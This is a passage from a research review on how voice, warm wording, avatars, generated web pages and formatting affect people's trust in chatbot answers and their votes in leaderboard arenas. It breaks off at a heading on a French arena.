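Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, came close to such a test by adding a voice to text that stayed on the screen. Their 2,165 participants, American adults aged 18 to 90, used a mock chatbot that gave scripted answers. They clicked a button to send each of 20 ready-made questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Half only read the answers, and the other half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers began with "Here's what I found" for some people and "Here's what the system found" for others. According to *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, which re-analyses the same experiment, the rating questions appeared only after a standard interval long enough for the recording to finish.

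People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more human-like, by about 0.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25. But the voice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they would check the answer elsewhere.

Rated accuracy increased only slightly. In the study's statistical model, a typical participant had about a 33% chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" after reading it, and about a 38% chance after also hearing it.

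It is also less certain than the published figures suggest. The model gives the voice's effect a standard error of 0.004, but some participants were much more generous than others, and the variance of that generosity was 2.44. With 2,165 people split evenly between the two conditions, these differences alone should produce a standard error of about

√(2.44 / 2165) ≈ 0.034

In the researchers' model of perceived risk, which has the same design, the standard error is 0.03. With an error of that size, the effect on accuracy would be about three standard errors from zero instead of 23. That would still be good but not overwhelming evidence that the effect exists.

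People who heard the voice could still reread the text on the screen, so an inability to reread doesn't explain the increase in rated accuracy. Social presence is a reasonable explanation, since people who found the system more human-like also found it more trustworthy, though this is only a correlation. The voice may not have made people worse at spotting errors, because they could still see the words, but the experiment cannot show this either way because the answers contained no planted errors.

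The word "I" had much less effect than the voice, and no overall effect on rated accuracy, risk or human-likeness. When the system called itself "I", its answers about medication seemed slightly more accurate and less risky, while its answers about careers seemed slightly less accurate and more risky. The researchers speculate that "I" makes the system sound like an expert when it discusses medication, but like someone giving an opinion when it discusses careers. They also note that people may have stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times.

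The later analysis compared four generations among 1,485 of the same people. The voice increased ratings of accuracy and human-likeness by similar amounts in each generation, although the youngest adults gave lower accuracy ratings overall. This shows that the effect was not confined to one age group, but it is not a replication because the data are the same.

### Studies that found no effect or favoured text

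A chatbot's appearance alone is not enough to make text more credible. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people four short factual texts as still images resembling ChatGPT, Wikipedia or a plain page. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups, and ratings of competence, clarity and engagement did not differ significantly either. With about 200 people in each group, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one in Anderl's first experiment.

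The wording did make a difference in that study. Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's own introductions, and read them faster, but did not find them more trustworthy.

In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) had participants ask GPT-4 about health through a text chat, a smart speaker and a home-made robot with a speaker inside. Each person tried all three and rated their trust in the information after every search. Average trust was highest for text, but the only significant difference was between text and the robot (p = .024; text versus smart speaker, p = .628).

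The study reports 16 participants, although its interviewee labels go up to 20. This sample is too small to detect effects as small as those in the larger experiments. GPT-4 also generated its answers live, so people did not receive the same words in each channel, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct.

The interviews are more informative than the scores. One participant said that with speech they were "only picking up certain things", whereas with text they could look back and decide what to ask next. Several people said being able to compare information made them trust it more. Others were used to looking up health information in writing, or thought numbered lists worked badly when read aloud. Rereading seems to have reassured people here, as one would expect if most of the answers were sound, whereas in Anderl's experiments it would have exposed planted errors.

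The evidence that people trust text more than speech is also narrow. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found two papers in which people trusted text more than voices or robots, but the papers share four authors and come from the same institution. The reviewers therefore treat them as one research programme rather than independent confirmation.

Tessitore and colleagues (2026) had people work through story-based tasks with ChatGPT by text or by voice, then answer nine questions about trust. Those who used speech reported more general trust in technological systems (p = .019), a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. Speech and text users did not differ significantly on ChatGPT's truthfulness, doubts about its accuracy, its usefulness or how easy it was to use. If there were no real effects and the nine questions were independent, there would be about a one in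 six chance of a result this strong on at least one question. The one difference was also about technology in general, so it is weak evidence that speech made ChatGPT's answers more credible.

### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things and asked different questions.

| Study | Comparison | Deliberate errors | People | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | Speech or typing chatbot instead of a page | Yes | 1,222 | Is this answer credible? |
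| Cohn and colleagues | Speech added to text | No | 2,165 | Is this answer accurate? |
| Huschens and colleagues | Still images of three interfaces | No | 606 | Is this text competent, trustworthy, clear and engaging? |
| Sun and colleagues | Live text chat, smart speaker or robot | Not checked | 16 | Do you trust this information? |

Planted errors probably explain much of the conflict between Anderl and Huschens. If conversation mainly makes people less critical, it should have little effect on text that contains nothing to criticise, and Huschens and colleagues checked their texts and found no major mistakes. They also used static images, so participants never watched a reply appear. Anderl and colleagues favour the static images as the explanation, but because the studies differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

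Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment supports the explanation based on errors. They gave 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts, presented as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a discussion forum post. The false texts promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. People rated these falsehoods as more credible in the ChatGPT and forum versions than in the article. Format had a medium-sized effect on discernment (partial eta squared = 0.07), and none of the formats used speech.

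The forum result suggests that an AI label is not the whole cause, because readers assume that people write forum posts. Both formats are conversational, which fits the idea that conversation makes people less wary. But a forum post also appears to share another patient's experience, so the two formats may have raised belief for different reasons. Most participants were students, and 80% were women. The true and false texts also covered different subjects, unlike Anderl's, which were accurate and inaccurate versions of the same answers. With only two falsehoods, the result could depend on those particular claims.

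Whether speech replaces text or accompanies it matters too. Anderl's listeners could not reread the answers, while Cohn's still had the text. Both groups rated the answers higher than readers did, which suggests that a voice has some effect of its own. Only Anderl's experiment found a loss of discernment, but Cohn's could not have detected one. An experiment that presented accurate and inaccurate answers as text, speech, or both would show whether keeping the text on screen prevents that loss.

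The wording of the question explains other differences in the results. In the two largest studies, speech raised ratings of particular answers but not of the system behind them. Cohn's participants did not trust the talking system more overall, and Anderl's generally trusted encyclopedias more. One possible reason is that people answer general questions from reputation and past experience, which a short experiment hardly changes, but judge a particular answer partly by how it comes across. Tessitore's results show the opposite pattern, but they are too weak to cast much doubt on this one.

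### How well the results apply to current assistants

Anderl's participants watched someone else use the systems. The researchers expect conversation to have a stronger effect on people who take part in it, because social presence should grow as they become familiar with the system. That is plausible, but people who ask their own questions may also know more about the subject, care more about the answer and ask a follow-up when something sounds wrong. The live studies by Sun and Tessitore can't resolve this because neither measured discernment.

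The best evidence on speech is also about three years old. Anderl and colleagues collected their data when ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and Cohn and colleagues had finished their experiment by January 2024. The Polish study is recent but has no spoken condition. Other new work tends to let the wording differ between speech and text. For example, *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Shi and Xue, 2026) examines people creating things with an AI, where speaking can change what they ask for as well as how they judge the result.

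No one appears to have used current assistants to repeat the comparison of a page, a typing chatbot and a voice. Users now have much more experience of chatbots and their mistakes, so they could be more critical. Synthetic voices have also become more natural and easier to follow, which could make them more convincing.

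## Do voices, faces and a warm manner raise other ratings?

A warm manner makes people trust an AI's answers slightly more, at least when the warmth is in the wording. There is much less evidence that a face or body does this, because most experiments that add one are tiny or change several other things at once.

According to the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues, people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth doesn't guarantee competence, but a good impression of one often improves the impression of the other, which psychologists call a halo effect. If raters respond to AI in the same way, a pleasant voice or a smiling avatar could make a system seem warm, which could lead them to trust it, think its answer is better and rate it higher.

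### How far warm wording spills over

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* measures this spillover in the most detail. Its 115 participants, mostly around 20 years old, typed their own questions to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, so the experiment tests wording, not channel. For 58 people, the instructions varied warmth and competence independently, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. The other 57 talked to versions that differed in two kinds of empathy. Each person had two exchanges with each of nine combinations and rated every combination on seven-point scales.

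The table shows how many points each rating rose between the lowest and highest level of warmth or competence.

| Rating | More warmth | More competence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | 2.83 | 0.86 |
| Perceived competence | 0.40 | 2.97 |
| Human-likeness | 1.31 | not significant |
| Trust | 0.60 | 2.31 |
| Usefulness | 0.53 | 3.02 |

The warmth and competence instructions each moved the rating they targeted by nearly 3 points, so their effects on other ratings can be compared fairly. Besides having a larger effect on trust, competence raised usefulness ratings almost six times as much as warmth did. Warmth had a small halo effect, as people rated the warmest chatbot 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. Competence had a larger one, adding 0.86 points to perceived warmth.

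Increasing warmth from minimal to medium raised trust by 0.54 points, which was nearly all of warmth's effect. Going from medium to maximal made no significant difference. People may therefore be marking down cold chatbots more than they are rewarding warm ones. If so, making an already friendly chatbot friendlier would gain it little trust.

People can also find a system warmer without trusting it more. Those who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot 0.57 points warmer and 0.77 points more human-like than those who discussed biology or history, but the two groups' ratings of trust and usefulness did not differ significantly. With only 58 people split between the topics, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

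Instructing a chatbot to show more cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) raised trust by 0.50 points, while affective empathy (sharing the feeling) had no significant effect on trust. But the cognitive empathy instructions raised perceived competence by 0.80 points and perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31, so trust may have risen because the chatbot seemed more capable rather than more understanding.

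The chatbot also wrote new replies for each person, so instructions to be warm might have led it to give fuller or more personal advice. In that case, some of the 0.40-point halo would reflect better answers.

### Warm words around the same facts

*The Decision to Verify* avoids this problem by keeping the facts the same. The researchers prepared neutral answers to six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. They had a chatbot rewrite each answer to add emotional words, emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. Each of the 199 participants saw only one style, with three correct answers and three wrong ones. Participants could check anything online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

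Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people questioned the chatbot further, consulted another AI or looked at ordinary websites. Checking seemed to be mostly a personal habit, since 82 people visited websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

Warmth seemed to affect which answer people chose. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer (p = .030). For someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing it, that would raise the chance to 67%. The researchers emphasize this result because agreeing with a wrong answer does harm. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (0.66 on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.72), and it narrowly missed significance (p = .057). The data therefore fit a general tendency to agree with a warm chatbot at least as well as they fit a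 particular tendency to agree with it when it is wrong. Across all six questions, the effect was not significant (p = .077).

The statistical model adds another uncertainty because it adjusts for two ratings that warmth could have changed: how much participants trusted chatbots and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the answers. Hamada and Gu (*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, 2026) warn that adjusting for something the treatment may have changed undoes the benefit of random assignment.

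Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Four of them counted this against the chatbot, including one who complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

This mixed reaction fits a study of chatbot personalities in which kindness and enthusiasm seemed to affect credibility differently. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, had GPT-4 rewrite three answers (on landmarks in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film) as if by people high or low in each of five personality traits. They showed screenshots to 190 people, who rated the information's credibility out of 7. Agreeable versions scored 4.83 and disagreeable ones 3.81. Extraverted versions scored lower than introverted ones (4.71 against 5.34), the opposite of what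 the researchers had predicted. They suggest that a very sociable, energetic manner may make people doubt a chatbot's reliability.

The largest difference was for conscientiousness, where the high version scored 5.57 and the low one 3.85. But the highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words, compared with 141, and included exact cooking times and alternative ingredients, so people had good reason to prefer them. Conscientiousness, which is close to competence, again mattered much more than agreeableness, which is close to warmth. When Byeon and colleagues analysed all five perceived traits together, an extra point of conscientiousness went with 0.44 more points of credibility, and an extra point of agreeableness with only 0.12.

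In a smaller experiment, a friendly manner made no difference to trust. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly version used humour and emojis, and the scientific one used statistics and technical terms, but both contained the same facts and error. Perceived competence averaged 11.45 out of 15 for the friendly version and 11.39 for the scientific one. Satisfaction, agreement with the chatbot and the accuracy of people's answers did not differ significantly either.

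This study had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The scientific version also sounded more expert, so the friendly version may have gained trust through warmth and lost it by seeming less knowledgeable.

Degachi and colleagues found that people opened the chatbot's sources more often in the friendly version, but that result is fragile. Two-thirds of the participants never clicked on a source, while four opened source pages more than 20 times each. The statistical model assumes that the variance of these counts is about equal to their average, but in the raw data it was about 16 times the average. The published p-value of .007 is therefore probably much too small.

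Compliments may build trust by making a chatbot feel more like a social partner. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with more than 200 people, a chatbot that gave compliments scored 4.10 for social presence, compared with 3.56 for a neutral one. People who felt more social presence also reported more trust, though this is only a correlation.

Warm wording is a particular concern for preference data because two answers to the same prompt can differ in warmth. A pleasant voice shifts the ratings of both answers equally, so it doesn't change which one wins, but praise in only one answer could decide a close vote even if its effect is small.

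### Adding a face or a body

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a voice to a virtual human that could show facial expressions. Ten people with psychology training pretended to be distressed first-year students and talked to an AI acting as a supportive peer. They rated two versions with a face and two without, each from 0 to 10.

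| Rating | Voice alone | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.50 | 7.05 |
| Quality of the conversation | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| How well it addressed their concerns | 8.15 | 7.20 |

The voice alone came out ahead on all three, but the margins are small for so few people. Each average rests on 20 ratings, and the trust ratings had standard deviations of 1.76 and 1.50. If the ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

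√((1.76² + 1.50²) / 20) ≈ 0.52

The difference of 0.45 is smaller than its standard error, so the data are compatible with a face raising trust by about half a point or lowering it by 1.5. The gap in the last row is about two standard errors, which is more suggestive. However, the virtual human ran on the Soul Machines platform and the voice alone ran on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, so the voice and the timing of the conversation could have changed along with the face.

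The interviews suggest that the averages may hide opposite reactions. One participant said a friendly face made it easier to talk, while another found the virtual human's negative expressions distressing. A third liked the voice alone because it let them imagine someone they trusted. If people differ this much, a study needs a large sample to estimate even the average effect, and that average will describe few people well.

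Six people in a pilot study rated a 3D-printed robot less helpful than a voice-only version of ChatGPT (2.83 against 4.33 out of 5). In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026) asked them to solve a small crossword with help from each system, both of which used GPT-4o.

The 1.5-point gap is large, but several things besides the robot's body could explain it. The robot spoke in a deliberately mechanical voice, needed a button press to start a conversation and had instructions to keep each reply to about 30 words. Participants said that ChatGPT's conversation flowed better and that its voice sounded more natural, though half of them still found the robot more fun. When asked which system they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, they averaged 3.00, the neutral point. Enjoyment, helpfulness and trust did not rise or fall together in this study, but a sample of six people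 is too small to show much about how these ratings are related.

A study of a medical avatar also suggests that the face may matter less than whether people can follow the words. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), the written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to trust. The avatar's hospital uniform contributed least, although its effect was still positive. The researchers think the text helped because the sound was not always clear. These findings are tentative because participants watched videos instead of talking to the avatar, and the researchers did not randomize the order of presentation.

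### A larger experiment with avatars

The best recent evidence that an avatar can influence people is about their choices, not their ratings. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four avatars, to type to a chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Before and after this, participants chose between products with more and less packaging in four simulated purchases.

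The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both had an ordinary identity, parallel instructions and the same environmental facts. People who talked to the woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four (uncertainty interval 0.10 to 0.67), after adjustment for earlier choices and personal characteristics. The chatbot had almost no effect compared with no conversation.

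Trust does not seem to explain this difference. After the conversation, participants rated their AI's credibility, meaning how attractive, trustworthy and expert it seemed. Higher credibility could account for about a quarter of the whale's advantage over the chatbot, but the researchers found no such link for the other three avatars, including Thunberg's, which had the largest effect on choices. They also caution that people may mean different things when they call a whale and a chatbot trustworthy.

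The avatar may not be responsible for the change in choices. Participants spoke to the avatars and heard them reply but typed to the chatbot, so the effect of the face can't be separated from the effects of hearing a voice and speaking aloud. People also speak faster than they type, so a spoken conversation of at least five minutes may have included more information. The unnamed woman did not improve environmental attitudes significantly more than the chatbot did, and none of the avatars made people more willing to donate or share climate information than having no conversation did.

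Earlier research gives no strong reason to expect that giving an agent a face or body helps in general. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite several reviews that do not support a consistent advantage across tasks. In one immersive study they describe, giving the agent a body increased people's sense of its presence but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

### Missing links between channel and judged quality

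Researchers have directly tested whether warmth raises trust, but mainly in text. They have hardly tested whether the channel affects how warm an AI seems. In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, adding a voice to text made a system seem more human-like and its answers seem slightly more accurate, but a system can seem human-like without seeming warm. The peer-support, robot and whale studies did not ask people how warm the AI seemed, so the faces may have failed to raise trust because people did not find them warm.

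The last step, that trust raises judged quality, is still an assumption. Warm wording raised ratings of both trust and usefulness in the Gemini experiment, but people may trust a chatbot because its answers seem useful, or warmth could affect the two ratings separately.

One experiment could test most of this sequence by having an actor record the same answers in a warm voice and a flat one, then playing them with and without a face. Separate ratings of warmth, trust and accuracy would show which of these the delivery affected. To test the last step, researchers would also need to change trust independently, for example by telling some participants that the system had a poor record.

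Hamada and Gu have built a tool that could help researchers test whether a face changes ratings. It adds an avatar to an existing voice assistant, and researchers can show no avatar, a still one or one whose mouth moves with the speech. The assistant's voice and software stay the same, but its replies may differ because people might speak differently to a face. To isolate the avatar's effect, Hamada and Gu recommend playing everyone the same recording. They have not yet reported any results.

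## Do people prefer a designed page with images and controls to a text answer?

In experiments, people usually prefer the designed page, often by a wide margin. But the pages contained different material from the text answers, so the results do not show how much the design itself adds. There is also little evidence so far that people learn more or make fewer mistakes with a designed page.

### Pages written on demand

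A chatbot normally returns text with simple formatting, such as headings, bold type and tables. To produce a generated interface, the model instead writes code for a web page that runs in the user's browser. The page can include pictures, maps, quizzes or a working game. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system from Google. When asked to explain fractals in depth, the system produced a page with a fractal dimension calculator and sliders that build up a snowflake pattern step by step.

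The model can search the web and generate images, and small programs then fix common errors in its code. In an early version, about 3,000 words of instructions told the model to avoid "walls of text" and to build something interactive, such as a working clock for a user who asked the time, even when a sentence would do.

### Google's comparison of five formats

Leviathan and colleagues took 100 random prompts from LMArena and dropped eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. For each of the remaining 92, they compared five responses: the generated page, the model's usual formatted text, plain text, the top Google search result and a page by a human web developer. Two raters compared each pair and chose the left response, the right one or neither.

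The table gives each format's Elo score, a rescaled Bradley–Terry score. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The other columns show the votes when each format competed with the generated page, excluding neutral votes.

| Format | Elo score | Preferred this format | Preferred the generated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page by a human expert | 1800 | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| Generated page | 1736 | | |
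| Formatted text | 1438 | 13.9% | 82.8% |
| Top search result | 1352 | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| Plain text | 1174 | 3.0% | 97.0% |

Formatted text in turn beat plain text in 81.1% of comparisons and lost 1.1%. The researchers describe the plain text as "LLM output without markdown", which could mean the same answers with the formatting stripped or freshly written ones. The comparison tests presentation alone only if the answers were the same.

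The scores do not fully match the votes. Formatted text scored 85 points higher than the top search result, so it should win about 62% of their comparisons, ignoring neutral votes, but it won 46%. Its score is higher partly because it beat plain text more often than the search result did. Giving each format a single score assumes that raters judge every pairing in the same way, which they apparently did not do here.

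The human experts were freelance developers, paid $100 to $130 a page, who typically spent three to five hours on each. Their brief also called for interactivity and a preference for visuals over text, so the two leading formats followed similar instructions. The comparison did not include prose answers to the same prompts by a good writer hired for the task.

Raters never had to wait, because the researchers prepared every page in advance. In live use a page could often take a minute or two to generate, and some people would presumably rather have a text answer at once.

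The generated page did even better on 100 prompts that the researchers chose, beating formatted text in 90.5% of comparisons. These prompts included "maze generator and solver", "Cute monster gallery" and "freedom trail map". Text is a poor way to answer any of them, so this result is weak evidence about questions that suit text.

### A smaller advantage on people's own questions

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model plans a page, writes several drafts, scores them against criteria it writes for that question and revises the best one, for up to five rounds. Claude also wrote the 100 test questions, spread evenly over ten fields. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided the winner.

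Raters judged the page against the text answer overall and on seven qualities: fit to the question, efficiency, usability, ease of learning, clarity of information, looks and satisfaction. The table gives the page's win percentage first, then the text answer's.

| Judgement | Against Claude 3.7's text | Against GPT-4o's text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84, 12 | 69, 30 |
| Looks | 89, 3 | 80, 13 |
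| Clarity of information | 85, 9 | 54, 38 |
| Efficiency | 81, 14 | 54, 41 |

Against GPT-4o, the page's lead was 67 points for looks but only 13 for efficiency. In 26% of cases, Claude had produced a separate item alongside its text, such as a document or a visualization, and the researchers removed it so that raters would compare the page with text alone. This put Claude's text answers at a disadvantage, which may explain part of the difference between the Claude and GPT-4o columns, although GPT-4o might also have written better answers.

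The page had no advantage in one field, advanced AI and machine learning, where it won only 50% of comparisons. In data analysis and visualization it won 93.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary text works well for math-heavy explanations. That is plausible, but each field had only ten questions, and the lowest of ten such results will look low partly by chance.

The page had its smallest overall lead in the most realistic test. The researchers asked 76 people for five questions each that they would normally put to a chatbot, then had them compare a page and a text answer to each question, both generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The page won 193 of the 380 comparisons (50.8%) and text won 156 (41.1%). This difference would be barely statistically significant if every comparison were independent.

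Many people consistently favoured one format, so the comparisons were not independent. About 30% of participants chose the page at least four times out of five, and 18% chose text that often. If everyone had shared the same odds of choosing the page, those shares would have been only about 20% and 10%. The average win rate therefore doesn't show that one group prefers the page and another prefers text. The new test also used a different model and a different kind of question, so it cannot show why the page's lead shrank.

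### Why these results are not channel effects

Measuring the effect of the channel requires using the same words in both channels. The generated pages had different wording from the text answers, and often extra facts, pictures and controls. Sometimes the controls are the answer, as when a user asks for a memory game and gets one that works. It is reasonable to prefer the game to a description of it, but a developer can't infer from that preference whether an unchanged answer would get higher ratings on a designed page.

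Both studies show that preferences can shift a great deal even when the format stays the same. Chen and colleagues compared their pages with pages Claude 3.7 wrote when simply asked to help with a user interface. Raters preferred Chen and colleagues' more carefully developed pages by 75% to 17%, a bigger lead than the same pages had over GPT-4o's text.

Researchers at Google deleted the part of the instructions that described the system's general approach, including its emphasis on interactivity, along with the matching examples. The model still produced web pages, but their Elo score fell by 102 points, which corresponds to losing about 64% of comparisons with the original version. This suggests that raters were responding to what was on the page as well as to the web page format.

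Researchers could separate these influences by putting an unchanged text answer into a designed layout, then adding pictures, and then adding controls, but neither study did this.

### Do people do better with a page?

Neither study reports whether the answers were correct; Leviathan and colleagues counted coding errors but not factual ones. The efficiency score in the other study was based on raters' impressions, not on timed tasks.

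*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) measures success on tasks such as changing a flight booking. A task counts as a success only if the final database entry exactly matches the correct one. Nine AI models did the same tasks using either generated forms or ordinary text conversation. On average, the share of tasks they completed at least once in three attempts was 4.5 percentage points higher with the forms than with one of the text-based systems. But another AI played the user, and the systems differed in more than their interface.

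Replacing conversation with controls can make a task harder to complete. In a separate analysis of 800 failed attempts with generated forms, 52% never reached a valid interaction with the form. One form let the user select only one hotel when the task called for two, whereas in a text conversation the user could have typed both names.

Six human reviewers also completed 100 of the tasks, with the same information presented as text or as a form. The form cut the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. Some of that reduction arose because the researchers counted each form submission as one exchange, however many fields it had. They also chose tasks for which the forms worked reliably and let each interaction continue until it succeeded, so the result measures effort, not accuracy.

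Similarly, *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) found that when people needed help with complicated software, an assistant that guided them by changing the software's interface was faster than a chat assistant (p = .016). Accuracy was also higher, at 100% compared with 91.7%, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .156).

The best evidence on learning comes from a small experiment at Google, *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 60 high-school students to study a chapter on the adolescent brain either as a PDF or on a platform that had transformed the chapter with AI. The platform group scored 9.2 out of 12 on a test immediately afterwards, against 8.2 for the PDF group. They also scored higher a few days later, 4.7 against 4.0 out of 6, and rated their tool more useful.

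Besides changing the chapter's appearance, the platform rewrote the text for each student's grade and interests. Every student who used it also took its quizzes, which are known to aid memory. These students studied for an average of 31 minutes, compared with 22 for the PDF group. Heldreth and colleagues found no significant link between study time and scores within either group, but 30 students per group are too few to rule one out. The immediate advantage is also statistically fragile, because the published p-value of .029 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about .06.

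### Adding pictures to the same text

A fairer test of design keeps the original text and adds to it. Méndez and Such (2026), in *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, did this with the privacy policies of OpenAI and TikTok. Some of their 454 participants read the ordinary policy, and others saw the full text beside animated pictures that advanced as they scrolled.

People found the animated version more engaging and much clearer, but they did not understand the policy reliably better. Estimated accuracy on true-or-false questions was 75.5% with the animation and 73.6% with text alone. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 78.1%, with an interactive table of the main facts. Changes in trust were small and inconclusive. The study did not use AI answers, and the animation also added labels and summaries.

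*UncertaintyVis* (2026) also left the text available and added charts showing how uncertain its claims were. Readers answered 83% of questions correctly with the charts and 75% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .313).

Pictures can make a statement more believable even when they contain no evidence for it. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes experiments in which people judged trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts and peaches belong to the same evolutionary family. People called statements true more often when they appeared with a picture of the subject, such as macadamia nuts. Other researchers have replicated this effect, known as truthiness, several times. But adding brain images to neuroscience articles had little or no persuasive effect in a large replication.

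Some evidence suggests a similar effect in chatbots. In *Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (2025), 30 people compared a chatbot that included textbook images in its answers with a text-only version. Twenty considered the illustrated version more trustworthy and reliable, and three chose the text version. But several participants noticed that the illustrated answers were more detailed, and one trusted them less because they "gave too much information".

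Adding a written explanation to charts can raise trust. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added AI-written text to unchanged charts about how AI systems reach decisions. Among 128 people, the text raised trust by 0.26 points and perceived understanding by 0.35, both on five-point scales. A generated page that combines words and pictures might gain trust in the same way, because people feel that they have understood it.

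In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners who made charts with ChatGPT trusted them partly because they looked clear, although the charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws each. The participants usually checked a chart only when something looked wrong.

When Chen and colleagues compared a generated page with a text answer about how to conduct market research, raters called the page more professional and its advice sounder, even though the researchers considered the content similar. The researchers warn that a polished page could make people overconfident in false information. No one appears to have tested this by putting the same errors in a page and a text answer, as Anderl and colleagues did with speech.

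## How much do formatting and length sway votes in arenas?

Arena voters tend to choose longer answers and answers with more formatting. On a French arena, an answer with noticeably more bold text than its rival had 11% to 27% better odds of winning, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. But these figures come from ordinary votes, so they can't show whether bold text wins votes or better answers contain more of it.

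Chatbots usually format their answers in markdown, a code in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. The arena's website turns this code into headings, lists and bold text. Arena operators use a method called style control to estimate how strong each model is apart from the formatting and length of its answers.

### How style control works

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the gap between two models' scores. Style control adds a term for the differences in style between their two answers:

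P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap + style)))

style = c₁ × difference in length + c₂ × difference in headings + …

Each c is a coefficient that the operator estimates from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method to the site now called Arena, which the LMSYS research group ran at the time. The method covered four features: the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

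LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total for both answers:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so the difference between 40 and 20 tokens is 0.33, while the difference between 520 and 500 tokens is only 0.02. It then rescaled the differences so that one unit equals one standard deviation, which makes the coefficients comparable.

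The method can separate length from a model's strength because the same models compete on many prompts, and model A's answer is longer than its opponent's on only some of them. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the length coefficient is positive. A model that nearly always writes more than its rivals then gets a lower score, because length accounts for some of its wins.

A coefficient c is easiest to read as a change in odds, the number of wins for each loss. A difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^c. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, so an answer that is longer by one standard deviation has its odds multiplied by e^0.249, or 1.28. Between two evenly matched models, this raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 Elo points.

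The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, or 2% to 3% better odds each. But when LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, or 12% better odds. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so a formula without length attributes some of length's effect to lists.

With style control, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the 2024 ranking and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

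### What Arena does now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The influence of style on text votes seems to change slowly, since LMArena (2025) described the style coefficients as "fairly stable" in data collected between April and July 2025.

Search is an exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made the plain Bradley–Terry formula the default for its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently from chat votes. Answers based on web searches contain citations, whose number and apparent credibility may also influence voters, but none of LMSYS's four original features measures either.

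In May 2026 Arena corrected for two more biases, neither of them about style, by adding a term for each to the formula, as LMSYS had done for length. Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. In those contests, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company.

### Bold text and vocabulary on a French arena

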